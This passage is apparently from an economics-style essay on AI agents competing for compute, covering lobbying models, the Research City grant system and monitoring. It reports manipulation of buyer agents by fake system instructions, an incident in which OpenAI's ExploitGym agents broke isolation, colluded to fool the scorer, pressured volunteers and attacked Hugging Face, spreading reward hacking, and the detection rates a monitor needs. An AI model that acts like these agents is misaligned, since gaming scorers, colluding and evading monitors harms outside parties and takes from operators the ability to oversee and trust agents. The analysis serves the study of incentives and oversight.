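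They also tested fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it. The manipulation often worked on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, and fake instructions could redirect all of their payments to the manipulator. In Wang's exploratory tests, at least one kind of praise on its own swayed each of the four models except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still leaned towards listings full of sales language.

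However, resisting one form of influence does not protect a model from others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second of two identical listings 79% of the time. Instructions help only in some cases. In Wang's tests, a warning that some tools came from commercial partners changed the choices of one model in five. In the experiment by Cherep and colleagues, telling agents that the user distrusted expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the extra line. Operators can deal with order and timing more simply, by shuffling the list for every decision and holding back all offers until the last one arrives.

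## Research agents that apply for compute grants

Tool sellers compete for customers, but no headquarters divides a budget among them. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system that is much closer to an internal capital market. In its Research City, about ten thousand AI agents have done research using compute from a single pool, and a project gets a share only if its proposal wins a grant.

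### One pool and three judges

The agents belong to labs, which correspond to a firm's divisions. A few hundred are principal investigators. They write the proposals and keep the same identity and record across projects. If a proposal wins, its principal investigator directs about a hundred other agents on the project.

A human, called the mayor, opens each call for proposals by writing a brief, setting a budget and a time horizon, and choosing which labs to invite, but does not assign tasks. Every principal investigator in an invited lab then either writes a proposal or explains in writing why the work is not worth doing. Three AI judges score each proposal independently. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth the resources it would use, and the third whether the work is worth the risk. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants within the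 call's budget.

The design also includes something like a career, since a principal investigator's reputation depends on how its projects turn out and the designers can let the judges see that reputation. Reputation might restrain exaggeration, as it does for some managers, or it might give an agent a reason to want grants beyond the task at hand.

Labs have filed about 150 proposals over several calls, and a few tens have become projects. One small call drew close to a hundred proposals. Human scientists write few proposals because each takes so long. For an agent, a proposal is one more task, and Asaria and colleagues say the usual limit has disappeared. By comparison, the median in the European survey of finance chiefs was five proposals per division a year.

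The large number of proposals is not in itself evidence of lobbying, since the call asks agents to respond, and Asaria and colleagues do not report whether the agents exaggerate in their proposals. The deployment has run for only a few rounds, and nobody has yet compared it with another way of organising the same agents on the same compute. Its best result is a method for training language models with about 30% less compute, but the labs that tested the method disagree about it.

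One incident bears on the theory. An agent in a funded project listed the jobs running on the shared infrastructure, treated another lab's experiment as its own earlier work and cited the results. This may have been an honest mistake, but a record of past work is independent only if agents cannot claim each other's work.

### When lobbying becomes almost free

Economic models give different predictions about what happens when lobbying becomes easier. In the signal-jamming model, easier lobbying wastes more effort. A competitor lobbies until the effort of another unit equals its benefit, so λ* = Bφ/k, where λ* is the amount of lobbying and k sets how much effort it takes. With B = 10 and φ = 0.5, cutting k from 5 to 0.5 raises lobbying from 1 to 10 and the wasted effort, kλ²/2, from 2.5 to 25.

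This result assumes that a report can improve without limit. If rewriting could add at most 2 to it, the agent would stop at 2, and the waste would fall to 0.5 × 2²/2 = 1.

A contest gives a different answer. Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd (2007), in *Distributional conflict in organizations*, study organisations in which effort directly wins a share of a fixed prize. In the simplest version, n competitors divide a prize V in proportion to their effort, and each unit of effort costs c. A competitor who puts in x, when all of them together put in X, gets

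Vx/X − cx

All competitors stop when another unit of effort brings in only c. That happens at

x = V(n − 1)/(cn²)

Together they therefore spend

ncx = V(n − 1)/n

Total spending does not depend on the unit cost c. With V = 100 and n = 2, each competitor puts in 25 units if a unit costs 1, and 250 units if a unit costs 0.1. Each spends 25 in both cases, so together they lose 50, half the value of the prize. With a hundred competitors, they would lose 99 of the 100.

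The third possibility is that messages are free but limited in length. Total spending is then close to zero, but the allocator may stop learning anything from the messages, as happened with the tool listings in the Gemini markets. The main losses would be bad decisions and the time spent reading the messages.

Which model fits depends on what stops an agent from lobbying more. Writing one proposal may take almost no compute, but an agent can still use a lot by writing many versions and keeping the best. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) test how well AI models judge research proposals. To get realistic ones, they had a model write 80 for each question, and only a few survived the later rounds of selection. If Research City's agents could draft like this at their own labs' expense, they would be in a contest, and cheaper compute would only lead them to write more drafts. If the operator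 pays for one draft of fixed length, they are closer to the case of free messages.

Making writing easier can also increase the effort applicants spend on it, even when nobody is misled. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models strong and weak applicants who show their ability through written work. Suppose recognition as a strong applicant is worth 10 units of effort, and each improvement to the writing takes a strong applicant 1 unit and a weak one 2. Five improvements would take the weak applicant 10 units, which is enough to deter them, and the strong applicant spends 5. If AI reduces the effort per improvement to 0.4 units for the strong applicant and 0.5 for the weak one, deterring the weak applicant takes 20 improvements, and the strong one spends 8 units.

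If AI made polished writing equally easy for strong and weak applicants, the strong ones could not stand out through writing at all. This may be the normal case among agents, since an agent with a good project does not obviously write well more easily than a copy with a bad one. Vaccari's strong applicants can also offer evidence that AI is less able to fake, such as a supervised work trial. The equivalent for a research agent would be a small pilot experiment that the operator can check.

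### Telling good projects from good writers

The discussion so far has assumed that the allocator knows how much to subtract for lobbying. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) drops this assumption. Its agents differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve on that, and an observer sees only the result. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, the result reveals more about how good agents are at manipulation and less about what they would do if nobody were judging them.

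Suppose that in the small model the variances of project quality and noise are again 1, and the amount of lobbying varies between agents with a standard deviation of half its average. The allocator can subtract the average, but the variation around it acts as extra noise. At the original cost of lobbying, this lowers the best weight on a report only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.45, but at a tenth of that cost the best weight falls to 0.18.

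Waste rises only from about 2.1 to 3.4, instead of tenfold, because agents have little reason to improve a report that the allocator mostly ignores. Most of the harm now comes from worse decisions.

The larger number of proposals partly makes up for this. If everything in the example follows a bell curve, the top scorer among 10 proposals, at a weight of 0.45, is on average 1.04 standard deviations better than a typical project. The top scorer among 100, at a weight of 0.18, is 1.08 better. The allocator would be no worse off with 100 proposals, provided that the extra ones are as good as the rest and AI judges can read them using little compute.

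If all the applicants are copies of one model with similar instructions, they should exaggerate by about the same amount, and the allocator can subtract it. An operator might mix models to get more varied ideas, but then the applicants would exaggerate by different amounts, and the allocator could no longer apply the same correction to all of them.

Frankel and Kartik also show that showing a report to more observers can make it less informative for those who already rely on it. In Research City, a lab's papers go into a shared library and may affect both its reputation and the next call. The more decisions depend on a paper, the more a lab gains by making its results look good.

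### Cheap applications among people

AI has already made applications easy to write in some human markets. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each cover letter fitted the job. Before the release of ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less. By 2024, it helped only as much as bidding about $15 less.

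The letters had been informative because they took effort. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters, and effort predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job successfully. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time to write.

After ChatGPT's release, applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while the average time spent on each fell from 1.47 to 1.08 minutes. Multiplied together, these figures imply that applicants' total time per job rose from about 43 minutes to 68. The calculation is rough, because Galdin and Silbert could time only some of the applications and the pool of workers also changed. Still, it suggests that applicants as a group did not save any time. That result is closer to what happens in the contest than to what happens when messages are free.

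Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Independent records did not make up for the missing information, because reputation and the other characteristics that employers could see explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Where records are this poor, it would help little if allocators turned to them as predicted.

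Employers in the simulation lost almost nothing overall, because workers competed harder on price and wages fell by 5%. An allocator of compute has less to gain from such competition. Research proposals include a budget, so agents could compete by requesting less compute, but then the pool might go to projects that need little compute rather than to good ones.

In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced that it would accept at most six applications a year from each principal investigator. It explained that AI tools had made it easy to submit large numbers of applications, and that one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Few researchers had ever submitted more than six a year, so the cap stops extreme cases without affecting most applicants. It does not directly make applications more informative.

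### How well AI models judge proposals

This matters less if judges can recognize a weak proposal even when it is well written. Baig and colleagues asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

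People find this hard too. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, with unclear cases included. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and ten people may not represent their field. Their preferences also serve as the right answers, because nobody carried out the projects. A model that disagrees with them could in principle be right, though the test gives no evidence of this.

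Two of the models' errors would matter in a funding call. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Research City avoids this by scoring each proposal separately. Models also gave proposals too much credit for answering the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. This error is harder to avoid. Every proposal in a funding call answers the same brief, so an agent could probably gain by echoing its wording.

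Models do much better when they can run experiments. In Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), a model designs experiments for a fixed research problem, another agent carries them out, and the model decides what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human expert on each task, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The two tests measure different skills, and models may be better at learning from results than at predicting which proposal deserves money. An allocator could therefore give many small grants first and use the results to decide on larger ones, which would also make its decisions depend less on what applicants write.

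### Fees, caps and lotteries

Asaria and colleagues suggest an application cost, a cap per lab, or a quick triage before full review, and leave the choice open.

A fee would discourage agents with poor chances from applying. Suppose a hundred agents apply for five grants worth 40 credits each. The average applicant can expect to win 2 credits, and a fee of 3 would deter any agent that puts its own chance of winning below 7.5%. This works only if the agent would rather keep its credits than spend them. An agent without private benefits would have that preference only if it needed the credits for other work. The agent also has to know how good its proposal is, and the results of *TASTE* are not encouraging about that. A fee would also prevent a new lab without credits from applying.

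In the contest, cutting the number of applicants from 100 to 10 also lowers total spending only from 99 to 90. A fee or a cap would therefore reduce the reading of applications more than it would reduce lobbying.

Unlike a fee, a cap on proposals works even if the agent doesn't care about credits. If a lab has ten ideas and may submit two, each proposal takes the place of another, even though writing it takes no effort. A lab that wants to win will submit the two it thinks best, which reveals some of what it knows. But a cap requires stable identities. The NIH can count a researcher's applications, and Research City's operator decides how many labs there are. In an open market, a company could get around the cap by registering more agents.

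A cap per lab also moves part of the competition inside the lab, which Inderst and colleagues find can lower total spending on the competition. Suppose four agents compete for 100 credits. In a single contest, they spend 75. Suppose instead that they are split into two labs of two, and the labs first compete for shares of the budget. Once each lab has 50, its two members together spend 25 competing for it, so the two labs spend 50. The agents spend only 12.5 on the earlier contest between labs, because an agent that fights for its lab has to share the gain with a colleague and then spend more to secure its own part. The total is therefore 62.5, compared with 75 in the single contest.

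If the members of a lab never competed with each other, the two labs would spend 50, as two individuals would. Whether agents in the same lab would avoid competing depends on how copies treat one another's gains.

Splitting a shared compute pool into separate budgets does not always reduce lobbying. Inderst and colleagues show that separating two divisions of very different sizes into independent firms can increase total lobbying, because the stronger division had been discouraging the weaker one. They also cite work by Che and Gale showing that limits on campaign spending can increase total spending by giving weaker candidates a better chance. A cap that holds back the strongest lab could likewise increase total lobbying. Separate budgets also prevent the allocator from moving compute to the best project overall, which was the point of pooling it.

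Asaria and colleagues propose a lottery among proposals near the funding line to keep labs with an early reputation from winning everything. Depending on its design, the lottery could also reduce the reward for small exaggerations. Without a lottery, if the line is at 80 points, an agent that raises its score from 79.9 to 80.1 wins the whole grant. If every score from 75 to 85 has an even chance, those 0.2 points make no difference at 80, but going from 74.9 to 75.1 raises the chance from zero to a half. If the chance instead rises steadily from zero at 75 to certainty at 85, an extra 0.2 points add only two percentage points anywhere in the range, and a modest penalty for exaggeration could outweigh that. The lottery sometimes rejects the better of two proposals, but little is lost if the judges can hardly tell them apart.

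The design already keeps applicants and judges from exchanging messages. This rules out conversation, where AI persuades people most effectively, and makes it harder for a judge and an applicant to collude. An applicant can still write its proposal to please the judges, and it can't correct a judge who has misunderstood it. Even experts often misread proposals. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements between their researchers to one of them having misread the proposal. An operator could let applicants correct judges' factual errors in a fixed form, which would provide some of the benefit of a reply, but Asaria and colleagues warn that any right to reply would reopen the direct channel.

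### Whether an AI allocator can keep its word

Committing in advance helps an allocator more when lobbying takes little effort. In the earlier example, where errors cost the firm 20 per unit, committing to a lower weight saved little when k was 5. With k at 0.5 and no ceiling on lobbying, an allocator that can't commit gives the report a weight of 0.5, and errors cost 10 and lobbying 25, for a total of 35. Refusing all reports would cost only 20. The best choice is to commit to a weight of about 0.14, which brings the total cost to about 17.

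A chief executive is tempted to break such a promise once the reports are in. An AI allocator can be more reliable in some respects. The operator can fix the judges' instructions, the model version and the weights before anyone applies, and the software can then apply them without changes. The judges also don't need to placate managers and have no shares to sell. Unlike a fixed formula, which firms could always have used, an AI judge can read a proposal and exercise some judgement while following the same instructions for every applicant.

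Like the chief executive, the operator is still tempted to make exceptions. If the panel rejects a project that the mayor considers excellent, the mayor gains by overruling it. In Research City, the mayor may score proposals alongside the panel, rewrite the judges' instructions between calls and decide which labs to invite. To make the rule credible, the operator would have to publish it and give up the power to change it during a call, perhaps by letting an outside party run the selection.

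A fixed rule also keeps any mistakes in place. The judge of boldness scored proposals about twelve points lower than the other two judges did, on a 100-point scale. Asaria and colleagues do not know whether bold proposals are scarce or the judge is too harsh. If the judge is too harsh, a mayor who had promised not to interfere could not correct it until the next call for proposals.

Lobbying may also shift to decisions that the rule doesn't cover. The mayor wrote each later call in response to the labs' papers, so the papers affected what the city would fund next. That is a sensible way to run research, but it gives a lab a reason to end its papers with questions that it is well placed to answer. There is no evidence that any lab has done this. A binding rule for scoring proposals would not prevent it, because the papers influence the call before it opens.

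The commitment would be weakest if the mayor asked the agents to design better judges, which has not happened yet. Calls, invitations and judges' instructions are all text, which agents can rewrite. Asaria and colleagues point out that the agents cannot change the size of the pool, which makes it the natural place for human control. A fixed pool limits the total compute the agents can win, but they can still influence who gets it.

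## Copies that took risks for one another

A division manager would rarely ruin their own division's prospects so that other divisions could learn from the result. In July 2026, some AI agents did roughly that for one another. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks, and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

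*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be solved in the intended way, so many of the agents had impossible tasks. These agents looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway.

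### Teams, assignments and volunteers

Agents with the same task formed teams. The agent that started the main message board sent its notes to a duplicate with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, so that the duplicate could take over. By contrast, a manager who follows the "scorched earth" strategy hides information to become hard to replace.

The duplicate then assigned work to other agents, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed rules about who could change shared files and how to object to a plan. These rules often worked, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object, and another asked everyone to wait but found that someone had overwritten shared files anyway. The investigators attributed such conflicts to poor coordination.

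Some experiments that could teach the group about the scorer required an agent to risk its own task. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One reluctant agent was told that it had nothing to lose, because it had already spoiled its chance of scoring, and that the result could save hundreds of others. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. One recruit still had a very large budget but agreed because it thought its prospects were close to zero. The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments withdrew from it after deciding that the risk to its own task outweighed what the others might learn.

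Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators also relied on AI models to read most of the material, so the broad pattern is more certain than any single anecdote.

### What a shared goal changes

Economists have a theory for organisations in which nobody has a reason to lobby. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) proposed starting the study of organisations with an especially simple kind, the team, and he and Radner developed the theory in a 1972 book. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group whose members have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. They still have to work out what to tell each other and how to act on it, but none of them gains by misleading the rest.

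In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) applied the theory to managers who share a scarce resource. They pictured each manager as a computer that an engineer programs to serve the whole system. In their model, the resource manager announces a price, the other managers reply with how much they would want at that price, and the resource manager divides the supply. This single exchange works as well as sending the resource manager every detail about production.

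Lobbying managers would spoil this procedure by asking for too much. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) looked for pay rules that would make them behave like a team. Suppose an inflated request raises the profit of the manager's own division by 10 and lowers the other divisions' profit by 30. A manager paid a share of the division's profit will send it, but one paid a share of the whole firm's profit will not. A drawback, Groves notes, is that profit-sharing does not distinguish managers who perform well from those who do not.

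An AI agent might want its own instance to succeed, or it might want its group to succeed. The small model of lobbying can express the difference with a weight θ that the agent puts on other copies' gains, where 0 means that it ignores them and 1 means that it values them as much as its own. When two copies divide a fixed pool, one copy's gain is the other's loss, so the benefit of lobbying falls from B to B(1 − θ), and

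λ* = B(1 − θ)φ/k

With B = 10, φ = 0.5 and k = 5, an agent that ignores the other copy chooses a lobbying level of 1. The level falls to 0.5 at θ = 0.5 and to zero at θ = 1.

The result reverses if the allocator can give the whole group more, for instance by taking compute from other users. The shared goal that stops copies from lobbying against each other then makes them lobby harder for the group. If there are ten copies, suppose each gains 1 when any of them raises the allocator's estimate of their common project by one unit. An agent that ignores the others counts a benefit of 1 and chooses λ = 0.1, while an agent that values them all equally counts a benefit of 10 and chooses λ = 1.

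A team in Marschak and Radner's sense would include the allocator. The agents in the July incident behaved somewhat like a team among themselves, but they worked against OpenAI's instructions, which allowed only the intended solution to each task. An operator who wants to prevent lobbying therefore needs agents that care about the operator's aims, since caring about each other is not enough.

### Shulman's argument about copies

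Shulman (2010) explained in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* why copies of emulations might come to act as one organisation. Emulations are computer programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman expected competition to favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, which he called superorganisms.

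Much of the advantage comes from copies accepting deletion. A group could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a copy whenever a short task came up, then delete the copy and use the hardware for a fresh one. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would resist this, so those that accepted it would produce more with the same hardware and could outbid them for it.

Copies could also trust each other without contracts or courts. A group could test one saved emulation thoroughly, make any number of copies with the same loyalties, and delete each one before experience changed its values. Shulman adds that even a selfish emulation would want its future copies to get along. An emulation that makes two copies and cares equally about both does best if they also care equally about each other. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations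 or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

AI agents are already easy to copy and delete, but developers decide which models to copy. Competition would therefore favour loyalty among copies only if it helped the model do what its developer rewards. Such loyalty might help where developers train agents to work in groups.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in a reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that even creatures with identical values can coordinate badly, that copies that adapt to different tasks may drift apart, and that property rights, contracts and trade already achieve most of the gains at little cost. But he accepted that copies of one trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate.

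The July incident gives each of them some support. The overwritten files fit Hanson's first point. But he expected trade to matter most, and Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit exchanges of favours. In most cases, agents shared their findings without any clear benefit to their own task.

### How much the incident shows

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both kinds took part, so cooperation evidently did not require identical weights, though it may have required similar training. A researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent may also have treated an assignment from another agent as an instruction, much as the agents in the confidence experiments may have treated an announced payoff as one. Either explanation accounts for much of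 the help without assuming that the agents cared about other copies.

The agents were also not dividing a fixed pool, since one agent passing its task did not make any other less likely to pass. A general method of fooling the scorer would help the agent that found it as well as the rest, so self-interest was often enough reason to join in. In an AI-generated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 in helping others or returning favours. The investigators did not have time to check this analysis carefully. They noticed no free-riding, in which agents leave the common work to others, but found that agents preferred work that would help with their own task.

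The experiments in which agents risked their own tasks are better evidence of concern for the group, but an agent needs very little concern to volunteer. Suppose an experiment would ruin the volunteer's task but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, for an expected gain of three successes. A volunteer with a 2% chance of passing its own task should agree if it values another agent's success at more than about 0.7% of its own. If its chance were 50%, that threshold would be about 17%.

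The recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose, and the agent that withdrew had better prospects than most. Agents with little to lose diverted the most effort from their own tasks, which resembles the prediction that weak divisions lobby hardest, but they did so to inform the group and not to win a larger share for themselves. Because these agents had little to lose, the incident doesn't show that an agent with a good chance of winning compute would give it up for a copy.

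The transcripts also cannot show how common such cooperation is, because they come from agents that used the message board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Even among these agents, there was a hint of rivalry once a discovery seemed likely to run out. One agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had used it, in case a rush of other agents led someone to block the method.

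### When copies compete for a fixed resource

Copies readily compete when each has its own objective. The Gemini tool sellers used false claims to take sales from one another, and the agents in the confidence experiment exaggerated even though each had a rival running on the same model.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested whether agents can hold back from such a contest. They had copies of Gemini Pro, each in a separate session, bid for shares of a fixed resource. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, an agent that bids x against a rival's y receives

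2x/(x + y) − x

In the contest where cheaper lobbying did not reduce total spending, two selfish agents both bid 0.5, get half the resource each and keep 0.5 after paying their bids. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but keep 0.9. Each then has an incentive to bid a little more and take a larger share.

When Yao and colleagues told the agents to think only of the current round, the bids settled at the selfish level. When the agents had ten rounds and the prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, they cut their bids and came close to the best joint outcome. In one game, an agent that had bid 0.1 against its rival's 0.2 stayed at 0.1, reasoning that it was already better off than before and that its rival might follow.

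Much of this cooperation came from the prompt, which also suggested signalling with a low bid and punishing a rival that took advantage. The cooperation was also fragile. In a related game about how much to produce, an agent retaliated when the experimenters made its rival break the pattern, and it played selfishly in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. Agents with very different stakes also played selfishly. Cooperation among more than two agents failed when they could see only the total of everyone's choices.

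If the copies had valued each other's gains as their own, they would have had no reason to turn selfish in the last round. They seem to have cooperated because they benefited from it over several rounds, as people often do. A temporary agent that applies once for compute and then disappears would have less reason to limit its request, unless its instructions or training gave it a reason.

Cooperation between applicants can also both help and hurt the operator. If bids are simply wasted, lower bids leave everyone better off. But an operator may use bids to find out who needs the resource most. In the production game, agents whose stakes differed only slightly behaved as if they were the same, so their choices no longer showed which of them had more to gain.

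### How cheating spreads without a shared goal

Agents that all exaggerate in the same way may look as if they are acting together when they are only copying each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. The agents worked in teams without competing, and one agent's success did not hurt the others.

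In the first experiment, 7% of the agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Labelling the cheat as rejected only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record.

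Loyalty explains little of this. Showing single agents a working cheat without naming its source raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no further difference. Vaid thinks an accepted cheat acts as permission and supplies a working method. The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents running on another model, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

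Exaggeration in funding proposals might spread if applicants can read and copy the winners' proposals, as the Gemini tool sellers copied the best-selling listings. An operator could publish the winners' verified results without their sales pitches and let honest agents warn the others. In Vaid's networks, such warnings held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

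### Many applications from one source

Copies also make it hard to tell how many competitors there are. Suppose ten developers each send one agent to compete for a grant, and the judges cannot tell the proposals apart, so each developer has a 10% chance. If one developer sends eleven agents under different names while the others still send one each, its chance rises to 55%. The copies don't need to exaggerate or even communicate, because the developer doesn't care which of them wins.

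This works even when the judges can partly tell good proposals from bad. If a developer submits the same project ten times and the judges' errors are independent, the highest score will on average exceed what the project deserves by about 1.5 standard deviations of judging error. An operator who knows that all ten came from one source can average the scores instead, which reduces the typical error to about a third of that of a single score.

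The operator therefore has to know who is behind each application, which is harder in an open market than in Research City. Some agents in the July incident began signing their messages after one had accidentally posted under another's name. A digital signature can show that the same agent wrote two messages, but not that two agents work for different people.

### When rivals share the same mistakes

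Headquarters can learn something by asking one manager about another's forecast. Copies are less useful for this because they tend to make the same mistakes, as Hadfield and Koh expected. Suppose n agents each estimate how much compute a project needs, each error has a variance of 1, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If ten agents make independent errors, the variance of their average error is 0.1 times that of a single agent. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the ratio is 0.55, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.5. Agreement among ten such copies is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

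Shared errors do less harm when the operator only ranks the copies' own projects. If two copies overestimate their results by the same amount, the better project still ranks higher. If each copy's error has variance 1 and the errors have correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance 2(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 cuts it from 2 to 1. An operator can therefore rely on copies more when dividing a fixed pool than when deciding how large the pool should be. The size of the pool is also the decision on which copies with a shared goal would lobby together.

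In the July incident, the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine their transcripts for signs of cheating. Much of their joint work over several days was based on this belief, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer did not examine the transcripts this way. The agents did better when events could prove them wrong. One agent had a theory about when the next wave of system restarts would come, and others quickly rejected it when the wave didn't arrive.

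Rival managers have a reason to expose each other's exaggerations, but the agents on the message board apparently had none. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none of those agents did. The investigators' AI assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and once failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

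AI reviewers can still be strict when they have a clear rule to apply. Vaid's reviewer, for example, rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But reviewers have no such rule for judging a forecast of what a project will achieve, so an operator would do better to ask a model from a different developer, or to give the reviewer results that the applicants did not write.

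## Reading the logs of agents that ask for resources

In the signal-jamming model, managers lobby because headquarters cannot see them do it. AI agents leave far more evidence. An operator can check an agent's actions, such as the files it opened and the tests it ran before it asked for compute. Many agents also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An operator with access to the model itself can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it works, which other software can partly translate into words.

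The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can catch a system's misconduct. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. How much this matters for lobbying depends on what happens to an agent that gets caught.

### Detection without a penalty

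Suppose an exaggerated request wins b if nobody notices and costs the applicant F if the operator catches it. If the operator catches exaggeration with probability p, the applicant can expect to gain

(1 − p)b − pF

This is negative, so that exaggerating does not pay, only when

p > b/(b + F)

If b and F are both 10, the operator has to catch more than half of all exaggerations to deter the agent. If F is 90, catching just over a tenth is enough. If F is zero, as it is for an agent that cares only about the present round, no detection rate below 100% deters it.

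Suppose headquarters catches only one inflated forecast in ten, but a manager who gets caught loses a career worth 100. If the gain from an undetected exaggeration, b, is 10, the manager can expect to lose 1 by exaggerating and stays honest. An operator who reads logs might catch nine exaggerations in ten, but an agent with nothing to lose can still expect to gain 1, so it exaggerates. Logs raise the chance of being caught, p, and careers raise the penalty, F, but neither deters much exaggeration without the other.

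Detection is useful even when it deters nobody, because the operator can throw out the requests it catches. But monitors also flag honest applicants. If they do so with probability f, honesty has an expected cost of fF, and the threshold rises to

p > (b + fF)/(b + F)

With b and F at 10 and f at 0.1, p has to exceed 0.55 to deter exaggeration. If only 10 of 100 applicants exaggerate, a monitor with these error rates will flag five or six of them along with nine honest ones. No penalty is large enough to deter exaggeration if the monitor flags honest agents as often as dishonest ones.

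### What could serve as a penalty

Excluding an agent from later rounds is the closest equivalent to firing a manager. In the delegation game of Arghal and colleagues, the prospect of a second round restrained the model somewhat. Exclusion works only if the agent gives weight to later rounds and has a lasting identity like that of the principal investigators in Research City.

The operator can also impose the penalty in the current round, by rejecting the whole request. The agent then loses whatever an honest request would have won. Suppose an honest request would win an agent 6 and undetected exaggeration would add another 10. F is then 6, and the operator has to catch about 63% of exaggerations to deter them. An agent with a poor project, whose honest request would win nothing, has an F of zero, so this penalty doesn't deter it from lobbying. A deposit of compute could restrain both strong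 and weak applicants, if they need the compute for their tasks.

Retraining is different because it can work on an agent that isn't deterred by it. In the earlier model of invented details, training makes them rarer if drafts that contain one win less than half of their contests with drafts that don't. If a monitor spots inventions with probability p and those drafts lose automatically, a winning chance of 0.6 falls to 0.6(1 − p), and inventions become rarer once p exceeds about 17%. A monitor far too weak to deter a calculating agent could therefore still reduce habitual invention. However, retraining removes only the kinds of exaggeration that the monitor recognises. Any kind that it always misses still wins 60% of the time and becomes more common.

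Developers already use monitors in this way to some extent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misconduct during reinforcement learning and using them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a training run. The startup Gray Swan, whose benchmark is covered in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), also attributes much cheating to training. It recorded cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 over 25 scenarios, while models from several other developers had rates of 10% or more. A spread this large suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, unless the models that cheated least were also better at recognising the test.

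### What actions and reasoning reveal

*Monitoring Monitorability* showed across a broad set of tests that monitors that read an agent's reasoning do better than monitors that see only its actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind the answers helped further.

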